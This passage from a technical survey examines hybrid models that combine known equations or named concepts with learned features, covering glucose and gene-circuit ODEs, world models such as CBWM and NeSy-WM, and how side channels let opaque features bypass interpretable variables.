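The first column gives little evidence about which model is better, because its standard deviations range from 0.5 to 0.7. In the other columns, the standard deviations are 0.05 or less, and LHM's lead over the next-best model grows from 0.04 to 0.09.

The errors in the table are for the hospital's readings. Nobody had measured the five expert variables in these patients, so the table cannot show whether the inferred immune response was right. Qian and colleagues illustrate the inferred response with three patients. In one patient, who received two doses of the drug in quick succession, the inferred immune activity fell and then recovered as the drug wore off, much as a blood marker of inflammation did. But the equations already assume that the drug suppresses immune activity, so the match is weak evidence that the inferred values are accurate.

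The opaque features could also duplicate the expert variables. To discourage this, Qian and colleagues assume in advance that the starting values of c and z are statistically independent. Duplication is still possible, because the encoder infers both from the same readings and the neural equation takes c as an input at every later moment.

### Blood glucose and the direction of an effect

Exercise can make blood glucose drop dangerously low in people with type 1 diabetes. Zou and colleagues built models to predict glucose during the half-hour after a workout. They started from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of pre-clinical trials of artificial-pancreas algorithms. The simulator's latest version has more than 30 state variables, and they used a reduced version for their hybrid models.

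The data came from 143 exercise sessions by 78 people. Each model received four hours of glucose, insulin, carbohydrate, heart-rate and step-count data at five-minute intervals, and predicted the next six glucose readings. The researchers compared the full simulator, five purely learned models and three hybrids:

- one with time-varying parameters
- one with time-varying parameters and an additive correction
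- one with fully learned rates that kept only the dependency matrices.

The hybrids generally predicted glucose more accurately than either the simulator or the purely learned models. Zou and colleagues then gave each model three versions of the same future, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate after exercise, and checked whether it correctly predicted which version would lead to the highest average glucose. Most of the hybrid and purely learned models did not do significantly better than random guessing, which is wrong 67% of the time. In one example, the hybrid with fully learned rates predicted that eating nothing would lead to the highest glucose.

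The cause is that people usually inject insulin when they eat. Zou and colleagues reproduce the problem with one variable y and two inputs:

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

In the simulated data, x₂ is always almost exactly 1.5 times x₁. The true effects are +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so together the inputs contribute x₁ − 1.5x₁ = −0.5x₁. A model with effects of −2 and +1 has both signs wrong but fits the data just as well, because −2x₁ + 1.5x₁ is also −0.5x₁. A dependency matrix doesn't help, because it records that glucose depends on food and insulin but not whether each raises or lowers it.

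Zou and colleagues added the missing knowledge through a *causal loss*. During training, the model simulates three interventions whose correct order is known and computes the average glucose for each, G₁, G₂ and G₃. If intervention k should give the highest value, the causal loss is

L_causal = −log( exp(φG_k) / [exp(φG₁) + exp(φG₂) + exp(φG₃)] )

where φ is a positive constant. The loss is small only when G_k is clearly the largest. The full training loss is (1 − α)·L_pred + α·L_causal, where L_pred measures prediction error and α sets the balance. This is the second "hybrid" in Hybrid². Nobody has to know how much 50 grams of carbohydrate raises a particular person's glucose, only that it raises it more than none.

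As α, the weight on the causal loss, rose, the models made fewer ranking errors, and the hybrids improved fastest. Glucose predictions stayed about as accurate over a wide range of α but got worse when training used the causal loss alone. The test interventions were the same kinds used in training, but the models also got better at ranking insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios after training on insulin and carbohydrate separately.

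A model can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. A model that predicts one-tenth of the true effect of insulin would pass every ranking test, but using it to choose a dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Most state variables in the hybrid with fully learned rates are also poorly grounded. The researchers set only one of the five, glucose, to a measured value at the start. The other four keep their places in the diagram of what affects what, but no labels or equations fix what their values mean.

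### Many splits fit equally well

Even with known equations, a flexible network can take over part of their job. Loman and Baker show this with a protein that promotes its own production. If X is its concentration, A(X) the rate of production and d the decay rate, then

dX/dt = A(X) − d·X

Suppose a network learns A while training also fits d. Choose any other decay rate d\* and let the network learn

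A\*(X) = A(X) + (d\* − d)·X

The new model's rate of change is

A\*(X) − d\*·X = A(X) + d\*·X − d·X − d\*·X = A(X) − d·X

which is the original rate. The two models therefore agree on every trajectory from every starting point, and even unlimited, noise-free measurements of X could not distinguish them.

For example, let production be a constant 2 and the decay rate 0.5. At X = 3, the concentration rises at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With a decay rate of 0.8, the network can raise production to 2.9, and the concentration still rises at 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5. But if a drug doubles the decay rate, the original model predicts 2 − 3 = −1, and the alternative predicts 2.9 − 4.8 = −1.9. Someone who chose a dose based on the fitted decay rate could be badly wrong, even though the model had predicted all past data perfectly.

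Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, states the general rule for models that add a symbolic law to a neural correction. Moving any function r from the correction to the law leaves the sum unchanged, as long as each part can still express its new share:

m + h = (m + r) + (h − r)

Huang's laws describe learned features rather than expert variables, but the algebra is the same. In the extreme case, the network alone determines the model's output.

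### Penalizing the correction

A common way to choose the split between the known equations and the learned correction is to prefer the smallest correction that fits. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version called APHYNITY, which minimizes the size of the correction, averaged over the states in the training data, while requiring the whole model to reproduce the observed trajectories. The paper proves that the split is unique if, for any true dynamics, exactly one member of the family of physical equations is closest to them, a condition that many common families meet.

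They tested the method on simulated systems whose equations omitted a known effect. The table gives the average error in the fitted physical parameters.

| System | Omitted effect | Equations alone | Equations with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| Waves | Damping | 10.4% | 0.31% |
| Two diffusing chemicals | Their reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |

The learned correction greatly reduces the distortion that flawed equations cause in fitted constants, and the penalty also helps. For the chemicals, a network trained without the penalty left a parameter error of 6.39%.

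Penalising the size of the network's output can give a unique answer that is still wrong. In the protein example, suppose the data are spread evenly between X = 0 and X = 4. The network has to supply 2 + (d\* − 0.5)·X, and the average square of that quantity is smallest at d\* = −0.25. If the modeller rules out negative values, the best choice is zero, which would wrongly imply that the protein does not decay. The penalty works well when the known equations cannot imitate the missing effect, but here a lower decay rate can partly make up for the missing production.

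The penalty can also reduce accuracy. Huang shows that if the law m stays fixed and training adds λ times the squared size of the correction to the squared error, the best correction is

h = (gap left by the law) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the correction closes only half the gap. Yin and colleagues avoid most of the remaining error by increasing the weight on accuracy during training, so that the penalty mainly affects which model is selected from those that already fit.

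Another approach is to fit the equations first, then train the network only on the remaining error. Zou and colleagues did this for the hybrid with an additive correction, so that the network would not replace the simulator. But if the equations omit something important, fitting them alone gives the distorted parameters in the "equations alone" column above, and freezing those parameters prevents later training from correcting them.

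### Restricting what the correction can do

Modellers can also use what they know about the missing function. A cell can make protein only up to a maximum rate, so A(X) should level off at high concentrations. In the alternative model, A\*(X) contains the term (d\* − d)·X, which keeps growing or falling as X increases unless d\* = d. Requiring production to level off therefore recovers the true decay rate. A weaker requirement, that production never falls as X increases, excludes decay rates below the true one but allows any above it.

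These requirements apply to all values of X, but data cover only a limited range. A network's output can appear flat over that range and be wrong beyond it. It can also rise steeply within the range because the measurements stop before production saturates.

Restricting the network's inputs can also work. In another of Loman and Baker's examples, a second protein, Y, controls the production of X, and the network takes only Y as input. It cannot reproduce a decay term that depends on X, so perfect data would determine both the decay rate and the learned function. With realistic data, measuring X alone still left both poorly determined, but measuring X and Y together fixed this.

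In a chain of four species where only the last was measured, Loman and Baker required the learned function to decrease and to stay between known bounds. The decay rate was then almost as well determined as when they supplied the exact function. But they used the true bounds, and a modeller with real data may have only rough ones. If a restriction is false, the network cannot represent the true function, and the fitted parameters may shift to compensate.

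### Checking what the data support

Loman and Baker recommend two checks on a fitted model. To check a physical parameter, they fix it at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and record how well the model fits. If the fit is equally good over a wide range, the data do not determine the parameter. To check a learned function, they train 100 to 200 models from different random starting points and compare the functions that fit well. If those functions vary widely, the data do not determine which one is right. Close agreement suggests that the data do determine the function but does not prove it, because every run may have missed the same alternative. Both checks require many training runs.

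Replacing a known formula with a network does more harm in some systems than in others. In a three-species feedforward loop, the decay rate remained well determined even after networks replaced both unknown functions. In a model of an insect population, the same kind of change made parameter estimates, learned functions and predictions much worse.

In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) use identifiability to choose the network. Their method, iNODE, considers only networks with at least four observations per parameter. It writes each network as an explicit formula inside the equations, so the same method gives confidence intervals for the weights and the physical parameters. It then ranks the candidates by accuracy, simplicity and the width of those intervals, and can remove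 weights that are small and poorly determined.

One test simulated an epidemic in which the transmission rate changed over time and only the number of infected people was observed. A conventional hybrid with 34 parameters predicted the epidemic to within about 1%, but its transmission rate was off by 20.35%. The iNODE model had 8 parameters and an error of 0.16%. Network size alone cannot explain the improvement, because the conventional search had also tried a network of the same design. The two workflows also trained their models differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the identifiability check.

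More varied data helped more than longer recordings. With 60 measurements of one outbreak, the widest confidence interval was 1,757% of the estimated value. Extending the recording to 80 measurements reduced it to 474%, while splitting 80 measurements between two outbreaks with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%. But a second experiment on a patient or a power station may be expensive or unsafe.

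### Predicting beyond the training data

Modellers hope that known equations will improve prediction in new conditions. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto tested this on a simulated oscillator by supplying one of its two equations and having a network learn the other. From a new starting point, their 33-parameter model had errors below 1.5%, while a conventional hybrid with 881 parameters had errors of 23.9% and 26.4% for the two variables.

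Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, studied nerve cells, whose voltage depends on currents flowing through channels in the membrane. Each channel has gates. If x is how far a gate is open and V is the voltage,

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

where x∞(V) is the position the gate settles to and τ(V) is how long it takes. The researchers removed the potassium channel from a standard simulated neuron and trained a network to supply these two functions. The network reads only the voltage, and its outputs have meanings that a biologist can compare with laboratory measurements.

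The network was trained on a single voltage recording with an injected current of 15 picoamperes. The resulting model remained accurate for twice the training duration and for currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes. The learned functions were close to the true ones at voltages that were common in the recording and deviated from them at voltages that were rare. This helps explain the extrapolation, because a longer or somewhat stronger stimulus mostly takes the voltage through values covered by the training recording.

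Beck and colleagues counted a training run as successful if the voltage error fell below 2 millivolts. Of 20 runs with clean data and correct parameters, 85% succeeded. The success rate was 40% with the strongest measurement noise and 50% with the largest errors in the known channels' parameters. The researchers consider it a strength that the learned channel can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, but this also makes the learned functions harder to interpret. If a learned potassium channel compensates for a faulty sodium channel, the model may give the right voltage, but the potassium channel's functions no longer describe potassium alone.

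The researchers also replaced a 154-compartment simulation of a branched neuron with one compartment, a learned current and two latent variables. The simplified model reproduced the voltage at the cell body and ran up to ten times faster. Its latent variables represent the branches' combined effect rather than any particular biological quantity.

### Using the correction to find a faulty equation

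When training penalizes the size of the correction, a large correction suggests that the equations are missing something. In Yin and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the correction had a size of 132 when the equations omitted friction and 8.5 when they included it.

The size of a learned correction depends partly on how well training went. Yin and colleagues also tried a more general physical model that could represent any energy-conserving system. This includes a frictionless pendulum, so the general model needed a correction no larger than 132, but training produced one of 623. Someone comparing only the sizes would have wrongly blamed the more general equations.

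A single total also doesn't show which equation is at fault. *Time-varying* parameters can be more informative because each one belongs to a named mechanism. *Latent State Space Extension for Interpretable Hybrid Mechanistic Models* (2023) applies this to the growth of *E. coli* bacteria. Latent variables z drive the parameters θ of a simple growth model with state x:

dz/dt = A·z + B·x

θ = W·z + θ₀

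Training penalizes the entries of the matrices A, B and W. If all three are zero, the parameters stay constant and the original model remains. To set the strength of the penalty, the method first fits noisy data generated by the original model. Fitting this data requires no drift in the parameters, so the method strengthens the penalty until the drift almost disappears. If the parameters then drift substantially when fitted to other data, this suggests a real mismatch between the original model and that data.

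The test data came from a more detailed simulation in which the bacteria produce and consume acetate, which the simple model omits. The parameters stayed nearly constant when there was little acetate. When about 0.4 grams per litre built up, growth per unit of glucose fell, the glucose needed for maintenance rose, and the oxygen parameters shifted. A biologist could infer from this drift that the bacteria were using glucose and oxygen for something the model left out, but not that acetate was involved. The drift also need not match how the missing mechanism actually behaves over time.

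A penalized correction can also stay small when the known equations are wrong. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic and fitted a model with an incorrect infection-rate formula to the number of infected people alone. The model matched these data closely, so a penalized correction would have had little left to fix. Yet the model overestimated the total size of the outbreak and gave a narrow confidence interval around an incorrect recovery rate. Data on the number of recovered people would have exposed the error, because the model predicted that number incorrectly.

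## World models that keep concepts beside learned features

Hybrid differential equations require experts who already know roughly how a system works. No expert has an equation for how a camera image of a cluttered table will change when a robot arm closes its gripper, so a network has to learn the whole model from recorded images and actions. By default, every number in the learned state is opaque. Developers can make part of the state readable by adding variables with assigned meanings, such as "there is a mug on the table", beside the learned features. No equations constrain these variables, so their meaning depends almost entirely on labels.

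### The state inside Dreamer

Both of the world models described below extend DreamerV3, one of the models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested. Its opaque state z has two parts. The first is a memory h, which a network computes from the previous state and action without any randomness. The second, written w here, is a set of variables that the model samples at random. These are categorical, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains, so each takes one of a limited set of values, like a die. (Papers on Dreamer use the letter z for w alone.)

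Each step of the model works like this:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁)

wₜ ~ q(w | hₜ, oₜ) if an image oₜ is available

wₜ ~ p(w | hₜ) if no image is available

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and f, q and p are neural networks. The memory h can hold the cart's speed, which a single image does not show. If the cart rolls behind a pillar, p can assign probability to several places where it might reappear. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), combining the memory with the current image lets Dreamer estimate the state and its uncertainty when the sensors show only part of the scene.

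Other networks take h and w and predict the image, the reward, and whether the episode continues. Training penalizes errors in these predictions and the difference between q and p. The second penalty pulls p towards what the encoder infers from real images and q towards states that p can predict. The agent then practises on rollouts that use p alone, so it can try thousands of actions without using the real environment.

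People can inspect the predicted image, but some newer variants leave it out. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains the memory to predict a learned code for the next image instead of its pixels, and two other variants described in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) also match learned codes. A few named variables are more valuable in such models because an overseer has no picture to inspect.

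### Where the concepts go

World models often contain readable information that they weren't explicitly trained to represent. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes to two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong and recovered object positions and scores. Shifting the hidden state along a probe's direction changed the model's predictions in a related way, which suggests that the models use this information.

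A concept layer has an advantage over probes because it fixes in advance where the model stores each concept, and training keeps it there. A probe fitted to one training run will not work on another, and further training of the same network can rearrange the features the probe uses.

The idea comes from image classification. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one network predicts concepts from the image, and another predicts the label from the concepts alone. A bird classifier might first estimate the beak shape and wing colour, then use only those estimates to name the species. A strict bottleneck would discard information that most world models need. A list of the objects on a table omits the gripper's position and the direction of the mug's handle, so a model limited to that list could neither redraw the image nor plan a grasp. Developers therefore add a *residual*, a set of unlabelled features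 that hold the information the concepts leave out.

*Concept embeddings* loosen the bottleneck further by representing each concept as a vector. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the current input, eᵢ⁺ for "true" and eᵢ⁻ for "false", along with a probability pᵢ that the concept is true. It then mixes the two:

eᵢ = pᵢ·eᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)·eᵢ⁻

If the two vectors for "mug" are (2, 1) and (0, −1), a probability of 0.9 gives the mixture (1.8, 0.8), and a probability of 0.1 gives (0.2, −0.8). Later networks receive this mixture. The network computes both vectors anew for each input, so the vectors can also encode the mug's colour or position. This improves predictions, but someone who reads "mug: 0.9" sees only part of what the model passes on under that name.

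### Concept Bottleneck World Models

The Concept Bottleneck World Model (CBWM), from 2025, adds a layer of concept embeddings to DreamerV3. The layer takes h and w as input. For k concepts, it outputs k mixed embeddings and one residual embedding, each with m numbers, for a total of m(k + 1). The agent's policy and the networks that predict the image, the reward and the end of the episode all take this output as input. With 50 concepts and 16 numbers per embedding, they would receive 816 numbers, 16 of them from the residual.

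Training adds two terms to Dreamer's usual loss:

L = L_Dreamer + β_con·L_con + β_orth·L_orth

The concept loss compares each probability with a label cᵢ, which is 1 if the concept is true and 0 if it is false:

L_con = −Σᵢ [cᵢ·log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)·log(1 − pᵢ)]

If a mug is present, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The orthogonality loss is meant to keep the residual from duplicating the concepts. For each training example, it averages the size of the dot product between the residual and each concept embedding:

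L_orth = (1/k)·Σᵢ |eᵢ · e_res|

Two perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero but can still carry the same information. If the mug's embedding is (p, 0) and the residual is (0, p), their dot product is zero for every p, yet either one determines p exactly. The image network could then use the residual instead of the mug concept without increasing the orthogonality loss.

The researchers first trained the model on LIBERO-90, which contains 50 human demonstrations for each of 90 tasks in which a simulated robot arm picks up objects and puts them elsewhere. Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the researchers added recordings of random actions to teach the model what happens when the arm does something unhelpful.

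LIBERO-90 has no concept labels, so the researchers derived their own, which mainly record which objects are present, along with some states such as "grasped". On validation data, the model's average accuracy across the concepts was 91.9%, even though many objects were small or partly hidden. The significance of this figure depends on how often each object appears. For example, if a wine bottle appears in 10 of 90 equally common tasks, a model that always predicts "absent" is right 89% of the time. The researchers also chose the loss weights partly to keep concept accuracy above 80%.

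They judged the predicted images by eye and saw little loss of quality, with the labelled objects especially clear. Someone checking by eye would notice a missing bowl but could easily miss a gripper drawn a pixel or two out of place, which may matter more for a grasp.

In the main experiments, an agent learned one pick-and-place task in Robosuite, a robot simulator, and then had to adapt to a changed version of the task. The researchers compared CBWM with two reduced versions that kept the same layer. BWM had neither of the added losses, and BWM+O had only the orthogonality loss.

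| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The target object's starting position | All three adapted about equally well |
| The robot's starting position | All three adapted about equally well |
| Which object was the target | CBWM adapted better |
| Whether other objects blocked the path | CBWM adapted faster |

This pattern matches the list of concepts. "There is a bowl" stays true when the bowl moves 20 centimetres, so the labels didn't help the model with positions, though they did help when the change was in which objects were present. An operator reading the model can expect the same limit. The model could report that a person is in the room but have no readable variable for how close the person is to the arm.

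CBWM's embeddings also changed less during adaptation than those of the reduced versions, and the largest changes were in embeddings for concepts relevant to the new task. This stability helps oversight because a concept that people checked before the agent learned a new task is more likely to mean the same thing afterwards. BWM+O, which uses the orthogonality loss alone, also kept its embeddings fairly stable, but its learning results varied widely.

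But CBWM had more information than the models it was compared with, because it kept receiving concept labels while it adapted. A fairer test of the layer itself would include a DreamerV3 that predicts the same labels on a side branch, with no other network using those predictions. The researchers argue that this would not help adaptation, but none of their baselines tests it. A robot in a real kitchen would also need a person or another system to supply the labels for each new task.

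### Letting the reward depend only on symbols

In CBWM, the residual feeds into the reward prediction along with the concepts, so a person cannot tell from the concepts alone why the model predicts a reward. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) avoids this problem by making the reward depend only on a few named variables, or *symbols*, such as the agent's coordinates. Its Neurosymbolic World Model (NeSy-WM) keeps DreamerV3's h and w and still uses them to predict images.

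A small network estimates the probability of each possible set of symbol values s from h and w. People write the rule that says which values earn a reward. The model combines the two:

P(r | h, w) = Σₛ P(r | s)·P(s | h, w)

Suppose the goal is the cell in column 6, row 2 of a grid. If the network gives probability 0.9 to column 6 and 0.8 to row 2, the predicted probability of a reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A person can send the agent to column 2, row 6 instead by changing two numbers in the rule, without retraining the world model. Predicting when an episode ends works the same way. When positions are continuous, the network predicts a bell curve for each coordinate, and the goal is a region rather than a cell.

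The symbols leave out much that the agent needs. In the grid, the agent can only move forward or turn, so it has to know which way it is facing, but only the opaque features contain that information. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the symbols give the boxes' coordinates but not the player's. A person can therefore write the task in a few readable terms without describing everything the agent needs to carry it out.

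However, the symbols play no part in the dynamics. The model computes the next memory from the previous h, w and action, then works out the symbols. A person can therefore read the predicted position at every step of a rollout but cannot follow the rule that produced it. In the fully symbolic model of Andreoni and colleagues, people could rewrite how a door behaves. In a NeSy-WM, they can change what counts as success, but the model would need new training if a door started behaving differently.

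### How a wrong symbol creates a false reward

Rewriting the reward works only if the symbols mean what people think they mean. Tamassia and colleagues tried three levels of supervision. With full supervision, the model receives the true symbols at every training step, and training adds a penalty of −log P(sₜ | hₜ, wₜ), which is small when the model gives the true symbols a high probability. With partial supervision, the same penalty applies only in certain places, as if a building had position sensors in a few spots. With no supervision, only the reward and the end of the episode indicate what the symbols mean.

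The grid has four rooms, and the training goal is always the centre of the top-right one. Under partial supervision, the model is given the agent's true position only at the centre of each room. Suppose the network outputs "centre of the bottom-left room", with a probability of 0.9 for each coordinate, whenever the agent stands in a certain doorway. This mistake does not raise the loss. No label contradicts it, and the model still correctly predicts that the doorway earns no reward, because the bottom-left room earns none either.

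Then someone moves the goal to the centre of the bottom-left room. The model now predicts a reward in the doorway with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner that relies on this prediction can send the agent to the doorway and treat the task as finished. The new rule contains no error. The symbol was already faulty, much like the swapped goal and lava concepts in the earlier game, even though every prediction about the old task was right.

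Labelling only a few places encourages this error because the network can learn to always predict one of the labelled positions. To discourage this, Tamassia and colleagues add an entropy term that rewards less confident predictions. If the network is uncertain about the doorway and spreads its probability evenly over seven columns and seven rows, the false reward has a probability of only 1/49, or about 2%.

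Without labels, the network only has to distinguish the goal from everywhere else. It could give every other cell the same coordinates and still predict the training reward perfectly. Tamassia and colleagues conclude that the labels determine which changes to the reward people can trust. An operator who wants to set a new goal should therefore first check whether the model ever received labels there.

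### Moving to a new task

Tamassia and colleagues tested the design in two sizes of the four-room grid (MiniGrid), two sizes of a similar 3D environment (MiniWorld), and Sokoban. In MiniWorld, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and its position is continuous.

Models with full or partial supervision mostly learned the original task faster than DreamerV3, which never learned it reliably in the large grid or in Sokoban. The version without labels failed in the same two environments. Since it had the same restricted reward predictor as the supervised models, most of the gain in training probably came from the labels. In another test, the supervised models learned just as well when the image-prediction loss could no longer shape their state, whereas DreamerV3 did very badly without it.

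The researchers then moved the goals and tested planning with the supervised models, without further learning. A tree search tried sequences of imagined actions, with 256 expansions for each real move. Harder challenges started the agent further from the goal or required it to move more boxes. The figures below are success rates, each over nine episodes, listed with full supervision first and partial supervision second.

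| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small | 100% / 100% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 67% |
| MiniGrid, large | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 44% |
| MiniWorld, small | 78% / 89% | 100% / 100% | 67% / 67% |
| MiniWorld, large | 89% / 44% | 11% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sokoban | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 67% / 67% |

Overall, the model succeeded in 75.6% of episodes with full supervision and 69.6% with partial supervision. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most failures probably came from the limited search rather than from errors in the learned model. Each entry covers only nine episodes, so a difference such as 22% against 44% could easily be due to chance. Some successful plans were much longer than necessary. In the hard Sokoban challenge, the fully supervised model took an average of 72.5 extra moves.

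Training a new policy inside the model worked better than searching. The researchers froze the world model, changed the reward rule, and trained a new agent entirely in imagined rollouts. With full supervision, the agent adapted almost immediately in all five environments. With partial supervision, it struggled only in the large MiniWorld.

DreamerV3 has no rule to edit, so the researchers replaced the old rewards in its stored experience with those of the new task and trained a new reward predictor. It adapted only in the small grid, and only when they retrained the whole world model. Its failures in the large grid and Sokoban are less surprising, since it had not mastered the original tasks there. Yet the NeSy-WM without labels, which had not mastered those tasks either and received the same relabelled experience, adapted in four of the five environments. The restricted reward predictor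 therefore seems to help with transfer even when nobody has assigned meanings to its symbols. A person still could not read those symbols or safely use them to write a new rule.

People can only ask for what the symbols represent, even when the symbols are labelled perfectly. If the symbols are coordinates, people can write a rule that keeps the agent out of a room, but not one that makes it arrive facing the door, because coordinates don't include direction.

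### The same division in a language model

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, divides its internal state in a similar way at a much larger scale, although it predicts text and is not an explicit model of a physical system. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model with interpretability built in. In the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write that the vector behind each predicted piece of text is a sum of named concepts, unnamed learned concepts and a residual. Adebayo (2024), in the company post *Interpretable Intelligence*, updated in March 2026, reports about 33,000 named and 100,000 unnamed concepts. Training penalizes the named and unnamed parts for varying together, which would catch the (p, 0) and (0, p) example above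 but can miss more complicated relationships. Madsen and colleagues considered dropping the residual but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. They report an average score of 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also says that suppressing certain concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. But in an outside test by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), reported in *Interpretability without actionability*, the model missed medical hazards in 85 of 132 cases written by a physician. Their best attempt at adjusting hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of those misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers, and adjusting randomly chosen concepts worked about as well.

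## When opaque features carry what the interpretable variables should

A model's interpretable variables can be accurate and still have little influence on its predictions. That is one possible reason adjusting Steerling's hazard-related concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. Training for accuracy rewards correct predictions regardless of which features they rely on, and opaque features provide a *side channel*, a path to the prediction that bypasses the interpretable variables.

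Suppose the cart model has acquired another opaque feature, z′, which holds a copy of the speed, and that it computes the next speed from a mixture of the two:

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)·vₜ + ρ·z′ₜ − a·Δt

As long as the copy is accurate, v and z′ are equal, so every weight ρ between 0 and 1 gives the same prediction. The data therefore cannot determine ρ, and training may settle on any value in that range. At ρ = 1, the readable speed v has no effect on the predicted speed. An operator who compares v with the speedometer will find no error, regardless of the value of ρ.

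In that example, an opaque feature duplicates an interpretable variable. Information can also leak in a model with no opaque features, when an interpretable variable is *overloaded*, meaning its value carries more information than its name suggests. A concept such as "there is a mug" usually reaches the rest of the model as a probability. If the encoder outputs 0.91 for red mugs and 0.93 for blue ones, a person reads both as "mug", but a later network can recover the colour from the second decimal place.

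Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines overloading in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the label the model has to predict. The concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

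and about another concept Cⱼ if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a classifier whose prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck" of its concepts. Adding a residual openly gives up that property. Overloaded concepts also undermine it, but the design looks unchanged. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from static image classifiers, which take one image and output one label. Except for a measurement on the language model Steerling, the experiments below use static classifiers until the discussion of leakage over time.

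### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give a general form for classifiers with a side channel. For an input x, concepts c, side-channel features z and label y,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x)·p(z | x)·p(y | c, z)

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. One component predicts the concepts, another computes the side channel, and a third predicts the label from both.

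Concept embeddings also fit this form. Debot and Marra count only each concept's probability as c, and treat the two vectors that the probability mixes as z. By this definition, all 816 numbers in the earlier Concept Bottleneck World Model example depend on the side channel, not just the 16 from the residual.

The formula describes the model's *default mode*. In *bottleneck mode*, the model replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that doesn't depend on the input. This distribution can be the average of p(z | x) over the training data, or it can be learned separately. When the features form a vector, the researchers use the average vector. Every image then gets the same z, so only the concepts can make predictions differ between images.

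The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the fraction of inputs for which the model predicts the same label with the side channel on and off. A score of 60% means that switching off the side channel changes the predicted label for 40% of inputs.

A test-set score is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its likely error. For n independent test cases, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With n = 1,000, setting this bound to 5% gives ε ≈ 0.043, so a measured score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Guaranteeing that interval with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 4,600 cases.

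The score can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a model predicts a crash in 2% of cases, and does so only because of z. In bottleneck mode it never predicts a crash, yet its SIS is 98%. Anyone using the score for a safety monitor would have to calculate it separately for the cases where the model predicts danger.

SIS does detect duplication, which measures based on information can miss. An older measure, the concept completeness score, compares how much information the concepts carry about the label with how much the whole input carries. Debot and Marra note that a model can score perfectly while using a copy of its concepts in the side channel instead of the concepts themselves. The cart model at ρ = 1 does this. Replacing z′ with a constant would ruin its predictions, exposing its reliance on the copy.

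The penalties in the Concept Bottleneck World Model and Steerling are meant to keep z statistically separate from c, but this separation also does not guarantee that predictions rely on c. Even if z contains nothing about the concepts, the model can base its prediction on other information in z. A full copy of the concepts in z, meanwhile, does no harm if the predictor does not use it.

To reduce reliance directly, Debot and Marra add a penalty to training, which then maximizes

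log p(y | c, x) + α·log p(c | x) − β·D

where D measures the difference between the probabilities that the two modes assign to the labels, and α and β are weights. For the cart at ρ = 1, D would be large because the model needs z′ to know the speed. Training could shrink it at no cost in accuracy by moving ρ towards 0, since v contains the same information.

### Why a simple predictor can rely on it more

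Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up, a relationship called exclusive or (XOR). The concepts c₁ and c₂, one for each switch, are 1 when the switch is up and 0 when it is down. Together they fully determine whether the light is on.

Suppose the predictor is linear, so that people can read its weights. It predicts "on" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive. The light is off with both switches down, so b must be negative. It is on with only one switch up, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding these two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0. Since w₁ + w₂ + b is the score with both switches up, the model wrongly predicts "on" in that case.

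A linear predictor cannot compute XOR from the positions of two switches alone, but it can with a side channel, z. The network that computes z can supply one feature for "switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down" and another for the reverse. The linear predictor then adds the two features and can ignore the concepts altogether. Debot and Marra use XOR to show that a model may rely on its side channel even when its concepts contain all the information it needs. A neural predictor could compute XOR from the concepts alone, but people could not easily follow how. Making the prediction rule simpler can therefore move the hard part of the computation into features that people cannot interpret.

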